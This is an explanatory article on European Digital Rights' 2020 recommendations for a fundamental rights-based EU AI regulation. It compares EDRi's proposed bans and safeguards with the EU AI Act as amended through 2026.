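# European Digital Rights' 2020 recommendations for a fundamental rights-based EU AI regulation

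## What was EDRi answering, and what did its paper propose?

*Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2020) is a sixteen-page position paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations. EDRi published it on 4 June 2020 in reply to the European Commission's White Paper on artificial intelligence, the policy document in which the Commission, the EU's executive, sketched a future law on AI. EDRi wanted that law to ban some uses of AI outright. For other uses, it wanted human rights impact assessments, democratic oversight and protection against harms to whole groups. The AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024, also bans some uses, but its list only partly overlaps with EDRi's.

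EDRi is an association of organisations that dates from 2002, according to Digital Watch's *European Digital Rights*. It had 44 members in 2020, according to its *Annual Report* for that year, and its Brussels office had thirteen people in May 2021, including two interns. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers. The members include Privacy International, the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and noyb, which brings court cases and complaints over data protection. The Brussels office leads the lobbying on EU legislation, while members also campaign and litigate in their own countries.

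### The White Paper

Ursula von der Leyen, who took office as Commission President in December 2019, had pledged a new legislative approach to AI within her first 100 days, as Drozdiak (2020) reported in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*. On 19 February 2020, the European Commission issued a set of policy options for public comment in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The options have a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of certain uses.

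The first half of the White Paper is industrial policy. The Commission wanted to attract over €20 billion of investment in AI a year, build research and testing centres, train specialists and help small firms adopt the technology. It said it was essential that public administrations, hospitals and transport services "rapidly begin to deploy" products that rely on AI, and announced an "Adopt AI programme" to support their purchases. The second half concerns law. The Commission counted lack of trust among the main factors holding back uptake, so it could present regulation as a way to get more AI into use.

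Binding new requirements would fall mainly on "high-risk" applications. An application had to meet two tests together to count as one:

- It belongs to a sector where significant risks can be expected, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list these sectors exhaustively.
- The particular use is also likely to create significant risks, for instance of injury, or of legal effects on a person.

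Under these tests, a hospital's appointment system would escape the new rules. Healthcare may well be a listed sector, but a scheduling fault would not normally do enough damage to justify legislation. The Commission would also treat AI as high-risk in any sector when it is used in recruitment, in decisions affecting workers' rights, or for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database.

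Developers and users of high-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight, and some would have to pass an assessment before the product reached the market. All other applications would remain subject to existing law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and their makers could apply for a voluntary quality label. The Commission did not propose a category of banned AI, although the same document cited the Data Ethics Commission, a German advisory body that had recommended five levels of regulation with a complete ban at the top.

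An earlier draft, which Bloomberg obtained in January 2020, had come closer to a ban. It included a passage about prohibiting both public and private users from using facial recognition in public spaces for up to five years while authorities assessed the risks. By 30 January the passage was no longer in the text, as The Star reported in *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020).

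This retreat was less significant than it may seem, because the draft that raised the idea of a ban also argued against it. Drozdiak noted that the officials who drafted the passage had left the ban out of the three options they recommended, and had written that it "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". They preferred to concentrate on full implementation of the GDPR, according to the draft text quoted in Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*. A Financial Times report, published in Ireland as The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, cites one insider who said the Commission's departments never seriously discussed the idea and another who said "the security community" opposed it. Both sources are anonymous, but the draft's wording is consistent with their claims.

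In the published version, the Commission promised "a broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places. The words "if any" kept a ban possible, but they did not satisfy EDRi. According to Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*, EDRi's head of policy, Diego Naranjo, responded the same day that the EU must urgently prevent the deployment of mass surveillance technologies whose effects nobody fully understood. In May 2020, EDRi published a separate paper calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.

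### EDRi's reply

The European Commission first set 19 May as the deadline for comments, then extended the consultation to 14 June. EDRi submitted its answers ten days before the consultation closed. It released three documents together: the recommendations, its completed questionnaire and a guide for members of the public who wanted to submit their own answers.

Sarah Chander, then a senior policy adviser at EDRi, was lead author of the recommendations. Twenty-eight organisations took part in the consultation for the paper, and EDRi thanked ten by name for help with research and drafting, including Access Now, Article 19, Panoptykon Foundation and Statewatch. The argument takes up nine pages. The paper states EDRi's position and contains no new research. For evidence, Chander cites reports by campaign groups, academics, the Council of Europe and a UN special rapporteur. EDRi later discussed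 the recommendations with officials from two Commission departments, DG CONNECT and DG JUSTICE.

EDRi's completed questionnaire, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, allowed only 500 characters for each written answer, but its scores show where EDRi disagreed with the Commission. EDRi rated the six actions in the industrial half of the White Paper from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). It gave 5 to research, skills and work with member states, 3 to support for small firms, and 1 to both partnership with the private sector and promoting the public sector's adoption of AI. Its written comment was milder than that last score, opposing uptake in the public sector "in absence of evidence of substantial benefits" and of stronger safeguards, which leaves room for systems that have both.

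EDRi gave the top score to every concern about AI on the consultation form except "AI is not always accurate", which it gave a 4. It explained why in its guide, *Public consultation on the “White Paper on Artificial Intelligence”*. EDRi argued that companies often present the problems of AI as faults in data and tools that more data and more use will fix. It thought this missed a large part of the problem, because making a surveillance system more accurate also makes it better at surveillance.

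EDRi largely agreed with the Commission's proposed requirements for high-risk systems, scoring four of the six at 6 out of 6 and the other two at 5. It answered "rather not" on the voluntary label. On biometric identification, it chose the strictest answer available, that such systems should never be allowed in publicly accessible spaces.

### Boundaries first, then safeguards

These answers fit the recommendations' central claim that regulation has two tasks. The first is to draw legal boundaries, so that everyone knows which AI may be developed and used, and for what purposes. The second is to set safeguards for AI that falls inside those boundaries. Chander credited the Commission with clear proposals for safeguards but held that it had failed to set adequate boundaries. This is a fair reading of the White Paper, which offered no new limits specific to AI, though it did describe existing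 ones, such as the GDPR's general prohibition, with exceptions, on processing biometric data to identify people.

The order of the tasks matters because better training data or a human supervisor will not make a use of AI acceptable if it is incompatible with fundamental rights (the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial). Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now said in *Can the EU make AI “trustworthy”?* (2020), EDRi's announcement of the paper, that no safeguard could justify indiscriminate biometric surveillance or predictive policing, the use of data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. A critic can accept this reasoning and still dispute which uses are incompatible with fundamental rights, and most of the later argument over the AI Act was about that.

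Four principles underlie the paper: preventing violations of fundamental rights, addressing the collective impact of AI, ensuring democratic oversight, and holding someone accountable for violations and social harms. From these Chander derived seven recommendations to the Commission:

1. Review how AI affects fundamental rights, adjust the EU's coordinated plan on AI to match, and publish the result.
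2. Set criteria for when an AI system is legal, including a specific purpose, scientific evidence and democratic oversight.
3. Ban the uses that are incompatible with fundamental rights.
4. Define AI narrowly enough to leave out mundane and simple applications.
5. Allow no exemptions based on sector, size of company, or whether the user is a public body.
6. Require published human rights impact assessments for all applications.
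7. Create a clear system of oversight and enforcement, with complaints mechanisms and public statistics on the AI in use.

The second and third recommendations set the boundaries, and the last four concern safeguards. The fourth would limit what counts as AI, although the paper otherwise asks for more regulation. The sixth depends on that limit, because a duty covering every AI system would be too burdensome if the law counted every spreadsheet as AI.

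### Why law and not ethics

Chander based her case for binding rules on a "power asymmetry" between those who develop and employ AI and those who are subject to it. She took the phrase from a 2019 Council of Europe study by the legal scholar Karen Yeung. She argued that the asymmetry arises because the systems are opaque, partly by design, because governments and companies do not disclose how they use them in essential public functions, and because parliaments and the public have little say beforehand. A person whose benefit claim or visa application passes through such a system may not know that it exists, and so has no opportunity to object or contest the result. Private suppliers also gain partial control of public services that run on their software.

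The same reasoning supports legislation, because ethical guidelines leave compliance up to the stronger party, and the weaker party cannot go to court when a guideline is broken. EDRi warned in the questionnaire that voluntary, self-regulatory and ethics-based approaches weaken existing obligations, "impede access to justice for those harmed" and let companies avoid accountability. It objected to the quality label on similar grounds, since companies would be vouching for their own products.

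EDRi did not object to ethics guidelines. Its member Access Now had sat on the High-Level Expert Group, the Commission's advisory panel, and helped to draft the panel's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and EDRi wanted publicly funded research projects to follow them. The Commission had already decided that guidelines were not enough. More than 350 organisations had tested the panel's checklist, and their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. In 2020, EDRi and the Commission both wanted legislation, but they disagreed about how much of AI it should regulate and whether it should prohibit anything.

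### The AI Act in outline

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021, this time including bans. The European AI Fund's *The EU AI Regulation* counted the bans among the major improvements over earlier drafts, but described civil society's response as lukewarm. After three years of negotiation, the EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its first prohibitions due to apply from 2 February 2025, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Submits a Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation* (2024).

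The Act places duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it. These duties are heavier for riskier systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, which for most purposes can be grouped into three. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, may be used only if they meet special requirements. The remaining systems, which the Commission considers the majority, carry lighter duties or none.

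In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed some of the Act's duties and added a ninth prohibited practice. The new prohibition applies from December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

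## Which uses of AI did EDRi want banned, and which does EU law now ban?

Under EDRi's recommendations, a use of AI would be lawful only if it met general criteria for legality and did not appear on a list of bans.

Chander's criteria were a specific purpose, scientific and policy evidence, and democratic oversight. Democratic oversight would give national parliaments, oversight bodies and citizens some control over the design, testing and deployment of AI in the public sphere. Chander suggested "citizen boards" as one way to involve the public, and acknowledged that finding effective methods would take more research.

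These criteria put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. A police force that wanted crime-forecasting software, for example, would first have to produce evidence for it. The AI Act requires less. Providers of high-risk systems must state an intended purpose, but the Act imposes no general duty to show that a use is worthwhile or to get a parliament's approval for it. The main exception is live facial recognition, which police may use only where a member state has passed a law allowing it.

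### The case for prevention

EDRi wanted bans because it thought later remedies fail for some harms. People cannot complain about a system they do not know exists, and some harms are irreversible. In its May 2020 paper, *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, EDRi argued that biometric surveillance puts public spaces under continuous watch and permanently damages privacy, freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. If people stay away from a demonstration because cameras might identify them, compensation years later cannot restore their chance to take part.

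This reasoning justifies a ban only where the harm is serious and safeguards cannot prevent it. Chander argued this at some length for biometric surveillance but gave the other six proposed bans little more than a line each. She also conceded that deciding which uses to ban outright, rather than allow under conditions, would need further research and public debate, and she described the list as open-ended. The list is best read as an opening position, and some of its entries are too loosely worded to serve as law.

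### The seven proposals and the Act

The AI Act bans one of the seven uses largely as EDRi asked and three in part. It treats two mainly as high-risk and leaves most of the remaining one out of scope.

| EDRi's proposed ban (2020) | AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces | Partly banned: live identification by police, with three exceptions |
| AI that alone determines access to essential public services | High-risk, not banned |
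| Inferring emotion or sensitive traits in essential services | Partly banned: some traits everywhere, emotion only at work and in education |
| Predictive policing | Partly banned: predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality |
| AI at borders, and tests on marginalised groups | Mostly high-risk, no specific ban |
| Autonomous lethal weapons and identifying targets for lethal force | Military uses out of scope, no specific ban for police |
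| General-purpose scoring of citizens | Banned under certain conditions |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk uses of these kinds to 2 December 2027. Until then, the AI Act neither bans these uses nor subjects them to those duties.

The bans are narrower than their names suggest, because each applies only to systems that meet all of its several conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision on interpretation. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) summarises them in *Prohibited practices*.

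### Live facial recognition

EDRi's May 2020 paper called for an "immediate and indefinite ban" on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. The proposed ban made no distinction between live and recorded images, or between police and private companies. The paper also called for an end to funding for such processing and, if necessary, for the Commission to take member states to court.

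EDRi argues that scanning a crowd for one person is still "indiscriminate", because the system has to measure every face that passes and compare each one with its database. Thousands of people therefore undergo a biometric check without being suspected of anything.

After the Commission proposed the Act, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued for exceptions in a letter of 10 May 2021 to Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who had written with colleagues to express concern. Von der Leyen (2021) accepted part of EDRi's premise. She agreed that mass surveillance risks a chilling effect on democracy, and that "unconditional" use of remote identification can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from assembling. But she thought the technology could greatly help in finding missing children or acting against "a specific and imminent terrorist threat".

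Her solution was to prohibit live use by police in principle and allow narrow exceptions. Police would need specific grounds and authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and their use would be limited in time and place. She also cited help for visually impaired people, but this needed no exception because the proposed ban covered only law enforcement.

EDRi did not accept the exceptions. Its adviser Ella Jakubowska contributed to *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), an assessment of the finished law by a coalition of rights groups, published by Amnesty International. The coalition maintained that every use of live facial recognition in public spaces is an unacceptable violation of everyone's rights.

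Von der Leyen's safeguards limit how often police scan a crowd and whom they look for, but they do not fully meet this objection, because the cameras still scan everybody during an authorised search. EDRi's conclusion also depends on the premise that checking an innocent passer-by's face is a serious violation even if the system finds no match and deletes the data. Someone who considers it a minor intrusion can accept that the scanning is indiscriminate and still think that finding a kidnapped child justifies it. Neither Chander's paper nor von der Leyen's letter offers evidence of how often live facial recognition finds missing children.

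The adopted law follows von der Leyen's approach. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
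- locating or identifying a person suspected of a listed crime.

For the last purpose, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Springlex's *Annex II List of criminal offences referred to in Article 5(1)* (2024) reproduces the list of crimes, which includes terrorism, murder, kidnapping and drug trafficking. This exception goes well beyond missing children and imminent attacks, since searching for a suspected drug trafficker can be ordinary police work. Von der Leyen's letter mentioned an exception for suspects, but none of her examples of the technology's benefits involved a suspect.

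Before using such a system, police must normally complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in a database, according to a recital reproduced on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also need authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use, but in urgent cases they can start first and apply within 24 hours.

The ban has other limits that EDRi's proposal did not have. It applies only to law enforcement, so it does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, though the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data still apply. It also covers only the use of these systems, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, so a company can sell live facial recognition in the EU. Most of the other bans also cover putting a system on the market.

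The ban's most important limit is that when police film a crowd and identify people afterwards, the Act treats this "post" remote identification as high-risk rather than banning it. Amnesty International and the other coalition members called this a big error because they think the delay does nothing to reduce the harm. They have a point, because a protester who fears identification has the same reason to stay at home whether the police search the footage at once or a month later. Lawmakers defined "real-time" to include limited short delays, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so police cannot escape the ban by waiting a few minutes.

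The coalition also warned that the Act could lead to some live uses becoming legal for the first time in the EU. Each country must pass its own law before its police can scan a crowd, but the Act sets out which uses that law may permit. A government that wants the technology can point to these exceptions as a template.

### Hungary as a test case

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Civil liberties groups argued that the law breached the AI Act.

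If Hungarian police scanned a march live for this purpose, none of the exceptions would cover them. Attending a banned march is a petty offence punishable by a fine. It is not on the list of serious crimes and does not carry a four-year sentence. But if police compared recorded images with a database days later, Article 5(1)(h) would not apply. Whether the ban covers the search therefore depends on how soon the police carry it out, and the Act does not define a "short delay" in minutes or hours. Other law, including the Charter and data protection rules, could still prohibit the later search.

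The ban was also hard to enforce at the time. Article 5 had applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it would not apply until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's first yearly review of the list of bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

The case is also a problem for EDRi's criteria, because an elected parliament had approved the use. Democratic oversight does not protect a minority from a hostile majority, which is a reason to have bans as well.

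### Public services, emotions and sensitive traits

EDRi wanted to ban AI that "solely" determines access to essential public services or how they are delivered. Its examples were social security, policing and migration control. The AI Act does not ban this, but it classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions.

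An agency could avoid the proposed ban by having an official approve each decision, even if the official almost always followed the system's recommendation. Chander mentioned this tendency, called automation bias, elsewhere in the paper, but the wording of the ban does not address it.

EDRi also wanted to stop essential services from using AI that purports to detect emotion, mood, behaviour or sensitive traits such as race and disability. The Act has two bans in this area, and both differ from what EDRi proposed.

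Article 5(1)(f) prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban mostly covers settings that EDRi had not named. In the settings it had named, an authority may still use emotion recognition on a benefit claimant, a suspect or an asylum seeker, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

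The reasons for the ban do not explain this difference. The Bundesnetzagentur cites doubts about whether the technology works, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. It also cites the power imbalance between employers and workers and between schools and students. Both concerns are at least as strong when a border official interviews an asylum seeker.

In 2025, several respondents to a European Commission consultation asked for the ban to cover sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient, but flagged the matter for further consideration. This is a weak reason, because the high-risk rules had not started to apply, so they could not yet have been shown to fail.

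Article 5(1)(g) prohibits using biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban on inferring sensitive traits is broader in one respect than EDRi's proposal, since it applies in every sector. However, it omits disability, one of EDRi's two examples, and does not cover inferences from other data, such as a person's name or address. In its 2024 verdict, the coalition wrongly described this ban as limited to workplaces and education, a limit that applies only to the ban on emotion recognition.

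### Predictive policing

EDRi's list includes "predictive policing" without qualification. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. For example, police may not use AI to predict from facial features alone who will commit terrorism.

The word "solely" narrows the ban, which does not apply when the system supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The law classes such a system as high-risk instead. But the ban can apply to private companies that predict crime on the state's behalf or because the law requires it, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

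According to the guidelines, the ban also doesn't cover predictions about places. Software used to choose which streets police patrol is therefore still legal, and the Act's list of high-risk policing uses covers only those concerning individuals. This is a large gap from EDRi's point of view, because Chander's paper cited predictive policing as an example of AI that disadvantages whole communities and areas, and location-based systems fit that description best.

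### Borders and migration

The proposal to ban "use of AI systems at the border" is the broadest on the list. Read literally, it would cover automatic passport gates and software that schedules border staff. The paper's examples are more specific: lie detection in immigration applications, iris scans for allocating resources in refugee camps, and voice analysis to catch cheating in English tests.

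The AI Act contains no ban aimed at migration. It classes lie detectors and similar tools used by migration authorities as high-risk, along with systems that help examine asylum and visa applications. The coalition argued in 2024 that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration. That is somewhat overstated, because the ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data also applies to border guards. However, the ban on emotion recognition does not apply to them, and the Act's preamble excludes border control areas from the "publicly accessible" spaces where live identification is banned. AI in the EU's large migration databases also need not comply with the Act until 2030, according to the Amnesty International text.

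The European Commission considered proposals to prohibit AI in migration management and concluded that they did not appear to meet the threshold for a ban. Its review drew on 547 consultation responses, of which slightly more than 10% proposed new bans. The Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the existing list. It also analysed 3,791 incidents from a database compiled mostly from media reports. Secret systems used on people with little access to journalists are unlikely to appear often in such a database, so their absence would be weak evidence that they are harmless.

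EDRi also wanted a ban on testing AI on marginalised groups such as undocumented migrants. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Developers may test high-risk systems in those conditions if they meet certain requirements, and no rule specifically excludes undocumented migrants as subjects.

### Weapons and national security

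EDRi wanted a ban on autonomous lethal weapons and on other AI that identifies targets for lethal force, including in law enforcement and immigration enforcement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, so the Act does not cover autonomous weapons built for armies. It would cover a police system that selected targets, but Article 5 does not list such systems among the banned practices.

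The coalition was more concerned about the national security part of the exclusion. It feared that a government could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards, and argued that EU case law requires governments to justify such exceptions case by case. The word "exclusively" provides some protection, because a camera network also used for ordinary policing does not qualify for the exclusion. But the coalition found no clear national procedures for checking whether a claimed security threat is genuine.

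### Social scoring

The Act comes closest to what EDRi asked for on the scoring of citizens, and in some ways goes further. EDRi's proposal concerned "general purpose" scoring on a mass scale, in which a single score follows a person through life. Article 5(1)(c) also covers more limited schemes, whether run by public bodies or private companies. It prohibits rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

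These conditions leave ordinary scoring legal, such as a lender's use of relevant financial data. But the ban also covers some of the welfare systems that worried EDRi. One example, based on the guidelines, is a system that an agency uses to estimate the risk of benefit fraud from data such as ethnic origin or skin colour.

### Bans that EDRi did not propose

Article 5 also bans several practices that EDRi did not list separately. Two of the bans cover AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Another covers building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. It overlaps with EDRi's proposed ban on biometric surveillance, since CCTV footage often comes from streets and airports.

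The newest bans are on "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. In its 2026 review, the European Commission found that the existing ban on manipulation did not cover these systems, because they do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. The European Parliament approved the amending law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law adds two separate entries, bringing the total to ten, though people often count them as a single ninth ban. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

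The ban on intimate images covers realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented. It does not cover cartoons or pictures of imaginary adults. A user breaks the law only by deliberately generating the prohibited material. For providers, both bans apply to systems made to generate such material, and to general image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack reasonable safeguards.

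For those general systems, the ban blurs EDRi's distinction between boundaries and safeguards, because adequate filters can make an otherwise illegal image generator legal.

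## What safeguards did EDRi want for lawful AI, and which did the AI Act adopt?

EDRi wanted every lawful AI system to be subject to an impact assessment, public oversight and a complaints procedure. The AI Act contains versions of all three but limits most of them to high-risk systems.

### Sorting AI by risk

The White Paper would have placed most new duties only on risky uses of AI in sectors that the law listed as risky. Chander had four objections:

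- The division into high and low risk is itself a potential loophole, because systems in the lower class escape scrutiny.
- Sectors are too crude a measure of risk and could create further exemptions.
- A list of sectors cannot keep up with new kinds of AI, or with systems that move from one sector to another. It also overlooks the purpose of a system, which matters most for people's rights.
- The approach treats the problem as one of technology, when the main problems lie in how institutions govern and make decisions.

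The third objection is a little unfair, since the Commission's test considered the use as well as the sector. But apart from a few exceptions, the new rules would still not have covered a dangerous use in an unlisted sector. If the law had not listed housing, for example, software that screens tenants could have been exempt.

Chander did not discuss the practical case for risk tiers. An impact assessment takes staff time even when the system is harmless. If a library had to assess software that recommends novels, it would spend money to prevent very little harm. Regulators also have limited staff, and thousands of reports on harmless systems would leave them less time for the dangerous ones.

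Chander accepted some form of grading, since she wanted regulation to reflect "levels of harm", but she disagreed with the Commission about how to do it. The Commission wanted to list the risky categories in advance, which is predictable and takes little work but can miss some risks. Assessing each system, as Chander wanted, can find unexpected harms but requires assessing all the harmless systems too.

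The AI Act meets some of her objections. It replaces the sector test with a list of specific uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and separately covers AI in products that already have safety rules. A company that adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then requires the original provider to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas but cannot add new areas. EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), the network's response to the draft Act, had asked for the Commission to have that power.

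The first objection still applies, because a provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. This is allowed only if the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, and does not profile people. Amnesty International and its coalition partners blamed this exception on industry lobbying and called the result self-regulation. Providers must document their reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the document. But in 2026 lawmakers dropped the summary of the provider's reasons from the registration form, so outsiders can see which exception a provider relied on but not why it thinks the exception fits.

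### Which systems count as AI

Chander would limit the burden by defining AI narrowly, to leave out "mundane and simplistic applications". This fits badly with her argument that the main problems lie in governance. A city can do as much damage with a short formula that adds up points for debts and late forms as with a neural network. If the law excluded simple systems, the city could avoid an assessment by choosing the formula.

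"Mundane" might instead refer to a system's purpose, so the law would exclude a spam filter but cover a benefits formula. Lawmakers would then be sorting systems into risky and harmless ones after all. Chander's paper has no definition that settles which meaning is intended.

The AI Act has a similar problem. Its definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would probably cover the city's formula if software had learned the points from past cases, but not if officials had chosen them.

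### Harm to groups

EDRi argued that AI can harm a neighbourhood or a whole society in ways that individual rights do not cover. Predictive policing is one of Chander's examples. Software might send extra patrols to a district because the police recorded more crime there in the past. Those patrols would then record more offences, leading the software to send still more patrols.

Every stop may be lawful, and the software never makes a decision about any particular resident. A resident who complains therefore has trouble proving that they were personally wronged, even if police stop people in the district far more often than elsewhere. Data protection law may not help either, because crime totals for a street are not necessarily personal data.

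Chander also mentioned discrimination by financial status in targeted advertising and credit scoring. The EU's equality directives cover sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not poverty, so a company that shows worse offers to people it believes to be poor does not usually break them. The Charter forbids discrimination on grounds of "property", but it mainly binds public bodies. A simple ban on treating people differently by financial status would go too far, since a lender has to consider whether a borrower can repay.

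Some legal scholars have looked for remedies that do not depend on an individual victim. In 2021, Nathalie Smuha suggested borrowing from environmental law, which gives the public rights to information, participation and access to justice. She proposed impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and rights that people could use without showing that AI had harmed them personally.

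The comparison with pollution has limits. Scientists can measure a pollutant against a legal maximum, but no agreed standard defines how many patrols are too many. It is also unclear who speaks for a district, where some residents may want more police and others fewer.

The AI Act adopts a small part of this by requiring its impact assessment to cover risks to groups as well as individuals. But the police do not have to assess location-based forecasting software, because the Act does not class it as high-risk.

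### EDRi's impact assessment

Chander's paper requires assessments throughout a system's design and development. EDRi's completed questionnaire sets out a first assessment before the system is in use, with reviews during design, development, testing and deployment. Neither document specifies who would carry out the assessments, although the stages imply that developers would begin the work and the organisations using the system would continue it.

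The assessment would cover effects on society and institutions as well as on individuals. Chander took this approach from a 2020 recommendation by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. The assessment would also set out steps to reduce the harm, and anyone could read it. EDRi wanted external, independent bodies to check compliance as far as possible.

EDRi wanted consequences for systems that failed "to meet certain standards", possibly including a halt to their deployment. This power appears only in the questionnaire, and EDRi did not say what the standards would be. That is a serious gap, because an assessor can report that a system sends more inspectors to poor districts, but without a standard nobody can say whether the system has failed.

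By August 2021, EDRi had narrowed its demand to assessments of high-risk systems, carried out by the organisations that use them. It also added a duty to consult affected groups before deployment. Limiting the assessments was a considerable concession to risk tiers, though EDRi still wanted people to be able to seek redress for harm from any AI system.

### The AI Act's impact assessment

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. The coalition credits its own campaign with getting this duty into the final Act. The European Commission's *Article 27* places the duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to sort job applications does not have to make this assessment.

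Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they risk;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need the authority's approval to start. It must update the assessment when something changes. It can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider.

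In 2024, Amnesty International and its partners made three main criticisms of Article 27. The first was that deployers have to list risks but not prevent them or judge whether they are acceptable. This is true of Article 27, which asks only for measures to take once harm occurs. Elsewhere, however, the Act requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights before they sell a high-risk system, and to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But a provider may know little about the city or hospital where its system will be used.

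The second criticism, that deployers need not consult the people affected, is correct. The preamble only suggests that they could.

The coalition's third objection, about secrecy, was that deployers can avoid notifying the regulator for exceptional reasons of public security. This exemption is narrower than it sounds, because it covers specific systems that the regulator has authorised for a limited period. The coalition's complaint about secrecy in policing and migration is stronger, because it concerns the public database.

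Another weakness, which the coalition did not mention, is that the Act's list of infringements with EU-wide maximum fines generally leaves out Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends largely on national law.

Article 27 also gives no method for judging how serious a risk is. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements for a model template, and the Commission's AI Office must produce an official questionnaire. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers may copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment into the fundamental rights assessment. This avoids duplicate work, but data protection assessments focus on how personal data is handled, so a deployer that relies on them could easily miss harms to a neighbourhood.

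### Public oversight and the EU database

Chander wanted citizen boards to help oversee public purchases of AI. She criticised ordinary consultations for giving participants no power over decisions, and wanted the boards to go further. She also wanted national centres of expertise that worked closely with civil society, and public statistics on which AI is in use, what it is for and who developed it.

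The AI Act requires neither citizen boards nor centres of this kind. It does create an EU-level forum that includes both civil society and industry, but the forum can only give advice.

The closest thing to Chander's statistics is a public EU database. Article 49 of the AI Act requires providers to register most of the listed high-risk systems, and public authorities to register their use of them, including a summary of the impact assessment. The coalition was right that private deployers do not have to register, so the public may never see even a summary of the assessment a bank must make of its credit-scoring AI.

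AI systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the registration form and marks the items these entries omit, including the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment.

Police have a reason to keep some details secret, because suspects could use them to avoid detection. But this hardly justifies hiding which types of system a police force uses.

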